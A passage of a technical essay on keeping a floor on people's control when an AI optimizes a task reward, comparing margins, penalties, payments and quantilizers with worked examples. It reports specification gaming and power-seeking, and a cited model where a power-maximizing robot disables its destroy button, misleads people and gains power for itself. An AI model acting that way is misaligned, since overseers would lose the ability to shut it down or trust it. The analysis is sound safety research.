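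Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy that resembles a floor. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They caution that this rule would be hard to implement when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A floor at the present level of control would come close to holding control constant, but it would not do the same for anything else the task reward omits.

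The reply rebuts the claim of unlimited harm, but it does not show that the limited harm is acceptable. Neth criticizes the compactness condition for excluding every utility function that has a worst possible value, since proxies can fail people even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different test, Actual Balance, which is met when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it reaches that minimum is worse than the present one. If the test is met, a robot that maximizes the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

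The same test works with the floor as the minimum. In the original example, where all the courses are alike, going from 32 courses to 8 raises the task reward by 48 points and takes 24 courses away from the person. If each course is worth 1 point to the person, the exchange is good. If each is worth 3, the person loses 72 points of value for a gain of 48 and would have been better off without the assistant. Whoever sets the floor has to know how much the courses are worth to the person, which can't be determined from the task reward or the number of bits.

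Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that safety requires a great deal of such information. They acknowledge that most known cases in which AI exploited a flawed objective were harmless. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective defined on outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their result does not directly cover a floor on control, because such a floor depends on what the AI would have done as well as on what happens. Still, a single floor contains very little information about what people want, since it consists of one number and a formula that weights every option equally.

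*Chaining the evil genie* defends constraints by arguing that designers need only make a loophole harder to use than an acceptable plan, not impossible. This standard is reasonable, but the floor in the table doesn't meet it. The loophole is easier to use, because keeping only delivery slots earns 32 points more than keeping the jobs, flats and treatments.

Some losses would not reduce channel capacity at all. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* reports simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. An AI that knows the person's values perfectly identifies the best action at each moment and nudges that action's value upwards, with 1/200 of the force of the random drift in values. Within 10,000 steps, the person is choosing only one of the four. The simulations assume that the AI's suggestions change what the actions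 are worth, and a different assumption might give a different result. If the other three actions remain possible and their results are still distinguishable, channel capacity stays at 2 bits throughout, so no floor on it would stop the change.

A higher floor can make up for a poor measure, but it reduces the reward. With 24 delivery slots available, the floor would have to exceed log2(24), or about 4.6 bits, before the assistant had to keep even one job, flat or treatment open. To protect all eight of these courses, the floor would have to exceed log2(31), or about 4.95 bits. The assistant would then have to keep all 32 courses open, for a reward of 36. A rule that named the eight courses would protect them just as well and leave a reward of 60.

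## The view that the floor needs a margin

Raising the floor can compensate for a measure that counts the wrong options, but engineers raise limits because a system aiming exactly at a limit will cross it whenever something goes slightly wrong. A chemical plant often earns the most when it runs at the highest temperature or pressure its equipment can bear. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) write that the simplest way to handle binding limits like these is to hold the plant at them, possibly with a safety margin known as "back-off". On this view, an AI should likewise aim above the level of control that people need, because it will use up whatever slack it has.

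### Aiming above the floor

The AI does not know H(π), the control that a plan leaves people, and has to work with an estimate, Ĥ(π). With a margin of m, its problem becomes:

maximize R(π) over all plans π, subject to Ĥ(π) ≥ F + m.

Researchers call this constraint tightening. If the estimate for the chosen plan is too high by at most m, then H(π) ≥ Ĥ(π) − m ≥ F, and the person keeps at least the control that the floor requires. This condition is harder to meet when the AI has chosen the plan after searching through many.

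Suppose the assistant with the 3-bit floor may count some courses of action that are no longer open, so its estimate may be up to 0.4 bits too high. Without a margin, it keeps eight courses by its own count, but the person may have only 2.6 bits, or about six courses. With a margin of 0.4 bits, it needs an estimate of at least 3.4 bits, so it keeps 11 courses. This lowers the task reward from 84 to 78 but ensures that the person has at least 3 bits.

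The simplest margin is a fixed amount, which engineers can set by trial. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) trains a controller under limits tightened by margins called back-offs. Large back-offs ensure that the controller meets the real limits but reduce its performance, and small ones may not be enough. The method therefore looks for the smallest back-offs that keep the controller within the real limits with a chosen probability.

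*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) also tests its back-offs probabilistically. It tightens the limits on the plant's state, which the controller predicts from an imperfect model, but not the limits on the controller's inputs, which typically reflect what the hardware can physically do. Similarly, the assistant needs a margin for a guess about whether a job offer is still open, but not for a quantity it knows exactly.

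### Scaling the margin to uncertainty

A margin that is the same for every plan has to be large enough for the plan the AI understands least, so it is larger than necessary for the others. The margin can instead depend on how uncertain the AI is about each plan.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) developed a margin of this kind for methods that adjust a weight on cost during training. The weight rises when estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Such methods tolerate errors about reward better than errors about cost. Even if every reward estimate is too high, the estimates can still lead to good choices if they rank the actions correctly. But a cost estimate that falls even slightly on the wrong side of the limit moves the weight in the wrong direction.

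They demonstrated the problem with SAC-Lag, which adds such a weight to a widely used learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and reuses data collected by earlier versions of its policy. On two simulated tasks, they compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost and often broke the limit. One reason is that training favours actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost has been underestimated.

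Their own method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several neural networks to estimate cost. The networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. CAL then uses

mean of the estimates + k × standard deviation of the estimates

in place of a single estimate, where k sets the degree of caution. For a floor the sign is reversed, so the mean minus k standard deviations must be at least F.

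Suppose four networks estimate that a plan leaves a person 3.0, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 bits. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. With k = 2, the cautious estimate is about 2.8 bits, so a floor of 3 rules the plan out. If the estimates for another plan are 3.2, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.3, the mean is 3.25, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the cautious estimate is 3.15. The AI may use the second plan, although its mean is lower, because its estimates vary less.

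In the experiments, a larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a value held back reward. With k = 0, the system broke the limit much more often, and on two tasks it never settled within the limit.

CAL also has a way of reducing its own caution. Near the limit, it replaces the weight on cost, λ, with

max{0, λ − c × (cost limit − cautious cost estimate)},

where c is a positive constant. With λ = 2, c = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the weight is 3 when the cautious estimate is 35, but only 1 when it is 15. A policy over the limit therefore returns faster, and a policy under it has less reason to cut cost further. This keeps training close to one good policy, so the new data concern the behaviour that matters most. As the networks learn from these data, their estimates converge, the standard deviation shrinks, and the policy can move closer to the real limit. Wu and colleagues observed this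 in their tests. The cautious estimate approached the true cost, and CAL with k = 0.5 broke the limit much less often during training than a version that had a far larger k but no such adjustment.

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. In one task, where costs were sparse, even the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, so the margin was unreliable when the system had learned the least. A floor on control could have the same problem if serious losses of control are rare.

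Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for advertisers who had each set a target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the last two of the four weeks, CAL missed 17 to 18 percent of the targets, compared with 19 to 23 percent for four other methods, and it generated more than twice the payments of any of them. A floor on people's control that failed that often would still be a poor guarantee.

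### Shrinking the margin as data accumulate

A stronger guarantee needs a margin that provably covers the error, and the error should shrink as the AI gathers data. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved two such guarantees for systems that learn over many episodes of fixed length. The system starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or how its actions change the world. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best permitted policy from the start.

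Their first algorithm requires a strictly safe policy, meaning one known in advance to stay below the cost limit, and that policy's cost. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds an allowance proportional to 1/√(number of tries) to its cost estimate. It chooses only among policies that meet the limit with these allowances included, and favors those that might earn a high reward, so it still explores.

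At first the allowances may be so large that no policy qualifies, so the system repeats the safe policy until its cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit. By then, policies similar to the safe one also qualify, and the system can begin to improve.

With a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose, every policy the system runs has an expected cost within the limit, though the cost of a single unlucky episode can still exceed it. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

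The second algorithm knows that a policy with a certain cost below the limit exists, but not which policy it is. It adds a margin to the expected cost and reduces it over time. In episode n, the margin is

5ℓ²√(S³A) × (L + 1) / √(nL), with L = ln(16S²Aℓn/δ),

where ℓ is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The margin shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

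The algorithm may break the limit in early episodes, but the total violation stays below a constant, however long it runs. This total is net, so an episode below the limit can cancel out one above it. That is a weak assurance for someone who loses control in one episode and has more than enough in the next.

The margins in the proof are also far too large to use in practice. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where cost cannot exceed 10 per episode, the formula with δ = 0.05 gives a margin of about 127,000 in the first episode. If the safest policy costs 4 units less than the limit, the margin doesn't fall to 4 until about episode 2.4 billion, and until then no policy can meet the tightened limit. The formula does show how quickly a margin may shrink while the guarantee still holds.

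### What zero violation requires

Later work has reduced the reward lost to caution. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a smaller allowance based on how much outcomes actually vary, whereas earlier proofs assumed the worst possible variation. Their method still keeps to the limit in every episode, and its bound on regret is smaller than the best earlier one by a factor of about the square root of the episode length, which is 10 for episodes of 100 steps.

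Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend the guarantee to worlds with too many states to list, if rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of known features. They write the limit as a floor. In their simplified introductory version of the method, the system runs the safe policy only while its uncertainty about that policy is more than half the distance between the policy and the floor. If the assistant's safe plan is to keep all 32 courses open, which leaves 5 bits, it would follow that plan until its uncertainty fell to 1 bit. The number of rounds spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training.

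These guarantees still depend on a known safe policy. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove zero violation for systems that balance several rewards. Their method doesn't need to know the safe policy's cost in advance, because it can estimate that cost cautiously while running the policy. If no safe policy is known, the system has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a constant total violation.

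For self-driving cars, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller as the safe policy. For a floor on human control, an obvious candidate is often to keep open every option the person has now. This can require the AI to act, since bookings lapse and job offers expire unless it attends to them. The policy fails if the person's control is falling for reasons the AI cannot affect.

Zero violation also takes more data, and the amount depends on how far inside the limit some policy can stay. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call this distance ζ. It is the most slack that any policy can leave. They study a system that can query a simulator and must find a policy within ε of the best permitted reward. With γ as the discount factor, the number of queries it needs grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

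SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the policy may break the limit by up to ε, and

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if it must not break the limit at all.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ in the worst case. Under a strict limit, a small overestimate of cost can make the best policy appear to exceed it, and the policy chosen instead may earn much less reward. When ζ is small, that policy gives up more reward for each unit of cost it saves. The estimates must therefore be accurate to within an amount proportional to ζ. Because errors shrink as 1/√(number of queries), halving ζ requires four times as many queries.

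*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) obtains the same dependence for a system that has to learn by acting, without a simulator. For episodes of ℓ steps, a strict limit multiplies the paper's bound on the number of episodes by ℓ²/ζ². With 100 steps, that factor is 100 when ζ = 10 and 10,000 when ζ = 1. The paper guarantees zero violation only for the policy that the system returns at the end, not for every policy it tries while learning.

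These theorems concern costs that add up over time, so they do not transfer directly to bits of control. If the same relation held, raising the assistant's floor would also make it harder to respect. If the assistant can keep at most 32 courses open, or 5 bits, a floor of 3 bits gives ζ = 2 and a floor of 4.5 bits gives ζ = 0.5. The higher floor would then require 16 times as much data.

### The price of a margin

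If the multiplier changes smoothly as the floor rises, a small margin reduces task reward by roughly the multiplier times the margin. By that estimate, the assistant with a 3-bit floor should lose about 11.1 points for a 1-bit margin, but it loses 16.

The estimate is too low because the multiplier, like the number of courses, doubles with each bit and reaches about 22.2 at 4 bits. Integrating the multiplier from 3 to 4 bits gives a loss of 2 × (16 − 8) = 16 points. For any margin m, the exact loss is 16 × (2^m − 1), if we again treat the number of courses as continuous.

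| Margin (bits) | Courses open | Multiplier × margin | Actual loss of reward | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 11.1 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 32 | 22.2 | 48 | 48 |

The last column adapts a bound that both Liu, Zhou and colleagues and Liu, Li and Yang use. Designers can create a margin of m by mixing the best permitted policy with the safest one, which leaves the most slack, ζ, and giving the safest a weight of m/ζ. The loss is then at most m/ζ times the difference in reward between the two policies. The assistant's safest plan keeps 32 courses, which leaves 2 bits of slack and earns 48 fewer points than the best permitted plan, so the bound is 24 points per bit of margin. Bits don't average exactly as costs do, but the bound holds here because each additional bit of margin reduces the reward by more points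 than the one before.

The bound also shows why a margin greatly reduces reward when even the safest policy is close to the floor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) constructs a family of hard problems in which one choice yields no reward and ends ζ above the floor, while another yields 1/2 and ends ζ below it. If these were the only choices, the best permitted policy would take each half the time, for a reward of 1/4. A margin of m would reduce this to (1 − m/ζ)/4. A margin of 0.02 therefore lowers the reward from 0.25 to 0.225 when ζ = 0.2, and to 0.125 when ζ = 0.04.

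A multiplier can also mislead when the reward lost for each extra bit of control rises suddenly. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, shows that when a problem has several valid multipliers, the smallest gives the best rate of improvement from breaking the limit. A margin tightens the limit instead, which may lose reward at a higher rate. In the earlier example, a person has 24 delivery slots that each need 1 point of upkeep, and eight jobs, flats and treatments that each need 5. At a floor of log2(24) bits, the assistant keeps all the slots and nothing else. Lowering the floor slightly gains 16.6 points per bit, because the assistant can drop slots. Raising it slightly loses 83.2 points per bit, because only the options that need 5 points remain.

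Estimation errors can increase the reward lost to a margin. Vaswani and colleagues' bound on lost reward includes twice the multiplier times the margin, because the estimate of the best plan may be too low by as much as the margin. With a margin of 1 bit, the assistant needs an estimate of 4 bits. If its estimates are 1 bit too high, the person actually has 3 bits, and the assistant loses nothing compared with the plan of eight courses. If they are 1 bit too low, the assistant must keep all 32 courses and loses 48 points.

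### What happens at the raised line

The boundary theorem applies to F + m as it does to F. With a floor of 3 bits and a margin of 1, the assistant stops at 4 bits, as it would with a floor of 4 and no margin. The margin protects the person against errors in the estimate, but the assistant still uses all the slack above the raised floor. The margin also doesn't affect which options survive, so the assistant could still leave the person only a choice of delivery slots.

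A margin meant to cover error also shrinks toward zero as the error does. Suppose the floor is 3 bits and the assistant adds a margin of 1/√n bits after n batches of data. It keeps 16 courses after the first batch, 12 after the fourth, 10 after the sixteenth and 9 after the hundredth, while its reward rises from 68 to 82. The person loses seven courses only because the assistant has become better at measuring. Wu and colleagues intend their method to work this way, and it is sensible if 3 bits are enough. Anyone who wants the person to keep 16 courses for their own sake needs a floor of 4 bits, with a margin on top.

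The raised minimum may also be impossible to meet. If the floor is 4.5 bits and the margin is 1, the assistant needs 5.5 bits, or 46 courses. If it can't open new courses, no plan meets that requirement. Kitamura and colleagues point out that this can happen early in learning, when uncertainty is greatest.

A margin is more likely to make the problem unsolvable when different people have separate floors. Suppose the assistant has time to keep 32 courses open for Ana and Ben together, and each has a floor of 3 bits. It could give one of them 24 courses, or about 4.6 bits, and leave the other with 8, or exactly 3 bits. But it can't raise both above 4 bits, so no plan can give each of them a margin of more than 1 bit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the available slack as the largest amount by which a single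 plan can clear every limit at once, which here is 1 bit. The true slack is hard to estimate in practice, but a system can use any known positive lower bound instead, though it may then need more data.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the AI does when no plan clears the raised line. It can fall back on a known safe plan, as in the zero-violation methods, and accept a low reward, or it can reduce the margin and accept a greater risk of leaving people below the floor. The second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues applies a weighted penalty instead of strictly enforcing the limit, so it always has a policy to run but can break the limit in early episodes. A slack term would likewise let the AI go below the raised line, with a penalty per bit that the designers set.

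## The view that control should count above the floor as well

Designers who want the assistant to value control above the floor can add human control to its objective, so that reducing control toward the floor lowers its score. A margin does not do this. Designers can also have the assistant search less hard for the plan with the highest task reward.

### Paying for control

The simplest payment gives the assistant w points for each bit of control that the person keeps. With N courses open, its total reward is

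100 − 2N + w × log2(N).

Each extra course takes 2 points of upkeep and adds about w/(N ln 2) points of reward, where w is the reward per bit of control and N is the number of courses. The added reward shrinks as N grows and equals the upkeep at N = w/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72w. At 5.5 points per bit, the best number would be four courses, so the floor of 3 bits still binds and the person keeps eight. The person gains nothing until w exceeds 11.1, the multiplier at the floor, because below that rate the assistant scores higher by giving up a bit than by keeping it. At 22.2 points per bit, the assistant keeps 16 courses, the same number as with a margin of 1 bit.

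The two designs give different results when the task reward changes. Suppose a better use for the assistant's time doubles the task reward to 200 − 4N. Under the payment, the best number of courses falls from 16 to 8, and if the task reward doubles again, only the floor prevents further losses. Under the margin, the assistant keeps 16 courses however valuable the task becomes. Some designers would see the payment's flexibility as an advantage, since it lets the assistant give up options that have started to obstruct something far more important. But the person's control then depends on the scale of the task reward, which may have been chosen without considering control.

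The form of the reward matters too. If the assistant earned p points for each open course, its total would be 100 + (p − 2)N. With p = 1.9 it would close courses until it reached the floor, and with p = 2.1 it would keep all 32. No value of p makes 16 the best number. A reward per bit avoids this problem because each further bit requires adding twice as many courses as the previous one, so the extra upkeep eventually exceeds the extra reward.

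The same jump occurs in constrained Markov decision processes. In the earlier example, the two policies had costs of 15 and 65 and rewards of 20 and 30, and a cost limit of 25 led the system to mix them. Suppose we replace that limit with a penalty for each unit of cost. The system then follows the first policy if the penalty is more than 0.2 points and the second if it is less. The mixture never scores higher than both policies, and at exactly 0.2 all three score the same.

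### A limit or a penalty

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, has compared limits and penalties for a related quantity, impact, which is a score for how much a plan changes the world. Under a limit, the AI picks the plan with the highest utility among those whose impact is at most r. Under a penalty, it maximizes

utility − impact / r.

In both cases a larger r restrains the AI less. If we measure impact as the bits of control a person has lost, the limit sets a floor on that person's control, and the penalty subtracts 1/r points for each bit lost.

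The packages of 32, 12 and 4 courses earn 36, 76 and 92 points and take 0, 1.4 and 3 bits from the person. Under a limit, the assistant switches to 12 courses once it may take 1.4 bits, and to 4 once it may take 3. Under a penalty, it compares the points gained per extra bit with the penalty per bit. Going from 32 courses to 12 gains 28.3 points per bit, and going from 12 to 4 gains 10.1. With a penalty of 15 points per bit, the package of 12 therefore scores best, followed by 4 and then 32. Turner proves that the gain per bit always falls as the penalty loosens, because the AI takes the best trades first.

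He also proves that the AI would choose every plan it chooses under some penalty under some limit too, but the reverse is not true. If there were also a package of 16 courses that earned only 50 points, an assistant allowed to take up to 1.2 bits would choose it. No penalty would make the assistant choose it, because it gains 14 points for its one bit and the package of 12 gains twice as much per bit. A penalty may therefore be unable to produce a level of control that a floor produces easily.

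Turner's main concern is how to choose r without causing a catastrophe. He suggests starting very low and raising r slowly until the AI does something useful. This is safe only if useful plans appear well before catastrophic ones, a gap he calls a buffer. Suppose that utility lies between 0 and 1, that doing nothing has no impact, and that reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities that span at least 0.3. Once r reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the best reasonable plan scores higher than every plan whose utility is too low to be reasonable. If every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10, its penalty is at least 10/r, while its utility is at most 1 higher than that of doing nothing. The AI therefore cannot choose a catastrophic plan until r reaches 10, about three times the value by which a reasonable plan is sure to have appeared.

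Under a limit with the same figures, a reasonable plan appears by r = 1 and a catastrophe no earlier than r = 10, so the guaranteed buffer is larger. Turner still favours the penalty, arguing that catastrophes tend to appear later under it and that it reflects diminishing returns. His guarantee needs bounded utility. If a plan could earn 10^1000 points with an impact of 10^50, a penalty would allow it at almost any r, while a limit would exclude it. The starting value of r also has to be small in absolute terms, since the buffer gives only the factor by which r can rise. Turner suggests starting from the impact of something harmless, such as making one paperclip.

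For human control, the same procedure would start with a high reward and lower it. The assistant keeps all 32 courses at 44.4 points per bit, 24 at 33.3, and 16 at 22.2, so designers can notice the early losses and stop. A reward of p points per course would give them no such warning, because the assistant would go from 32 courses to 8 as soon as p fell below 2.

### An objective made of human power

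Heitzig and Potham go much further than a payment. The AI they analyse has no task reward at all and pursues only people's goal-attainment power. At each moment it combines the power I of each person into

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI),

where a larger ξ expresses a stronger aversion to inequality. It then combines P over time and over possible futures in a way that favours steady and certain power.

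The formula gives less weight to each further bit a person gains, and that weight approaches zero. In the earlier example with a joint floor, the cheapest plan left Ana 2 bits and Ben 4. With ξ = 1, P is then about 1.68. If Ben's power grew without limit, P would rise only to 2, and moving a single bit from Ben to Ana would also raise it to 2. With ξ = 2, if four people start at 1 bit each and one drops to none, no increase for the other three can make up for the loss.

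With a payment built on this idea, the number of courses left open would depend less on the scale of the task. If ξ = 1, the assistant could lose v × 2^(−I) points for each person, which is v/N for someone with N certain options. The best number of courses is then the square root of v/2, or 16 when v = 512. Doubling the task reward lowers it to 11.3, whereas the payment per bit would lower it to 8. The split between Ana and Ben also becomes more equal. Because Ana's courses need four times as much upkeep as Ben's, an equal payment per bit leaves him with four times as many courses, a gap of 2 bits, while the diminishing payment leaves him with twice as many, a gap of 1 bit.

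Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to maximize this objective fully. Instead, it picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the action leads to. If one action is better than another by one bit, the AI is twice as likely to take it when β = 1 and 32 times as likely when β = 5. With a low β, the AI more often takes actions that are disempowering by its own measure. A high β exposes people to errors in that measure. The measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those to bad values, which is the omitted-attribute problem applied to the measure of control.

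The objective produces some useful behaviour that nobody has to specify. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and slightly prefers quick results. The AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys. An AI that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

Heitzig and Potham also point out less welcome behaviour. In one of their models, the robot decides whether its pause button and its destroy button work. Each working button gives the person another bit of power, but the person has less power without the robot's help. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. If its help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100 and it discounts the future by 1 percent per step, it allows pausing only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in 11. Their approximation implies that, when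 pauses are rare, it allows the destroy button only if it expects a press less than about once in a thousand steps.

They also expect that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would lead to worse coordination, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. They leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI would produce them only where doing so raises measured human power. This defence works only if the measure is right, and they themselves give good reasons to doubt that it is.

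### A price for breaking the floor

A slack term also puts a price on control, but only below the floor. The AI may fall short by s bits if it gives up p points for each:

maximize R(π) − p × s, subject to H(π) + s ≥ F and s ≥ 0.

If the penalty for each bit of shortfall below the floor is higher than the multiplier, 11.1 points per bit, the assistant keeps eight courses open, as it would under a strict floor. With a penalty of 5 points per bit, it closes courses until only 3.6 remain, which leaves the person about 1.85 bits. Even after the penalty is subtracted, the assistant scores 3 points more than it would at the floor.

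Some designers would rather penalize the square of the shortfall, s, which punishes large violations more. When the floor binds, this always leads to a small violation, because a tiny shortfall adds almost no penalty. With a penalty of 50 × s², the assistant settles about a tenth of a bit below the floor.

Slack terms are useful when no plan can meet the floor, because they still leave the AI a permitted plan, but the penalty for falling short has to be high enough. In the earlier case, where no plan could meet a 4.5-bit floor plus a 1-bit margin, a penalty above 44.4 points per bit makes the assistant keep all 32 courses, the best it can do. At 22.2 points per bit, it keeps 16, which leaves the person with 4 bits. That is below even the original floor, which the assistant could have met. As long as some plan can meet the floor, designers can prevent this by keeping the floor strict and applying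 the slack term only to the margin.

None of this gives the assistant a reason to stay above the floor. Once the person has 3 bits, s is zero no matter how many more courses the assistant keeps.

### Searching less hard

Searching for the highest task reward pushes an AI to reduce people's control, so a less thorough search might weaken that pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how far general-purpose AI optimizes, because nobody can determine in advance when further optimizing a flawed objective will become harmful.

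A satisficer takes the first plan that is good enough. Suppose 60 points are enough for the assistant. If it starts from the present situation and closes one course at a time, it stops with 20 open. If it starts from an empty list and adds courses, it stops at the first plan that the floor permits, which has eight courses and earns 84 points. The person's control thus depends on the order in which the assistant considers plans. Current work on language models often satisfices safety instead of task performance. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) sets a threshold, like a floor, for the safety score of a model's reasoning, because maximizing the score could make the answers too cautious.

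A satisficer may also build a maximizer if that seems the easiest way to get a good enough result. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer partly to address this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction q. A quantilizer will rarely hand the task to a maximizer if hardly any people would.

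The guarantee holds because a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most ten times as great. If one plan in a thousand hides a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a big heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. An AI that maximizes a mixed objective, such as task reward plus a payment, has no such protection. As *when to use quantilization* points out, it still tends to settle on one action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

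But plans that reduce control to the floor or close to it are not rare. Suppose the assistant's possible plans leave between 8 and 32 courses open, spread evenly over that range. The best tenth by task reward leave 8 to 10.4 open, so a quantilizer that draws from them leaves the person with 3 to 3.4 bits. An average plan closes 12 of the 32 courses, so the bound guarantees only that the quantilizer closes no more than 120 on average, which is more than the total. To keep 16 courses open on average, the quantilizer has to draw from the best two thirds of plans. It then loses 16 points on average, as much as with a 1-bit margin, and sometimes still leaves the person at the floor.

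A better base distribution would help. If nine tenths of human assistants kept 24 to 32 courses open and the rest were spread evenly between 8 and 24, the best tenth would average 16. The protection would then be only as good as the habits of those assistants.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when quantilizing is the right choice. It splits true performance into the reward that designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the base distribution, then true performance is at least the expected written reward minus k/q, and no other method offers a better guarantee. With plans spread evenly from 8 to 32 courses, that guarantee is 84 − 24q − k/q. It is highest at q = √(k/24), so if k is 6 points, it is best to draw from the top half of plans. If the hidden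 part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitating the base distribution is safe. If it can be very good but only mildly bad, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the written reward was misleading. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real job was to stay up and travel. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. On all three tasks they did better than a system trained to maximize the written reward, which exploited that reward. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task of the three where the theory gave them a guarantee. The experiments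 support searching less hard than a maximizer, but only weakly support quantilizing over simply copying people.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Each draw with q = 0.1 can make a choice ten times as likely, so ten draws can make a particular sequence 10^10 times as likely. A weaker search also does not, in general, remove the tendency to seek power. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) apply to quantilizers too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers as an efficient safeguard because they restrict planning everywhere, including where full optimization would do no harm.

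In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) restrict only new behavior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers a very large loss possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to that loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value drops below a threshold. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that, for a broad class of events with simple descriptions, its own policy never causes one before a mentor has. Such an assistant would not be the first to close somebody's last bank account, but it could reduce people to eight courses if its mentors routinely did so.

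### A floor with a payment on top

A floor and a reward for leaving people control fail in different circumstances, which is the main argument for using both. The table shows how many courses the assistant keeps as the task reward grows.

| Design | Original task reward | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 3 bits | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Floor of 3 bits and margin of 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Floor of 3 bits with a slack term at 15 points per bit | 8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
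| Payment of 22.2 points per bit, no floor | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Diminishing payment (v = 512), no floor | 16 | 11.3 | 8 |
| Floor of 3 bits and payment of 22.2 points per bit | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With both a floor and a reward for control, the person has more than the minimum when the task is worth little and never less than the minimum when it is worth a lot. The margin row looks even better, but a margin keeps 16 courses even when the person would gladly give some up for a much better result. A reward also helps when it is too small to change the plan. At 5 points per bit, the assistant still stops at eight courses, but lowering the floor would gain it only 6.1 points per bit instead of 11.1, so it has less to gain from a loophole in the floor.

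The objection is that rewarding control above the floor brings back the faults of maximizing a measure, which were a reason for preferring a floor. The assistant will raise the score in whatever way sacrifices least of its other goals. In the earlier example with 24 delivery slots and eight important courses, the floor alone left the person with eight slots. A reward of 22.2 points per bit makes the assistant keep all 24 slots but none of the important courses, such as a job, flat or treatment. It keeps those only if the reward exceeds 83.2 points per bit.

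A floor on a bad measure at least gives the AI no reason to raise the score beyond the minimum. The board of useless switches described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues has a channel capacity of 9 bits, and the arrangement that lets the person reach every goal has 3.7. Both clear a floor of 3 bits, so the floor gives the AI no reason to prefer either one. A reward of 22.2 points per bit would give the AI nearly 118 points more for choosing the board, and this advantage grows without limit as switches or time are added. The diminishing reward with v = 512 would limit the advantage to about 38 points for this board and less than 40 for any board.

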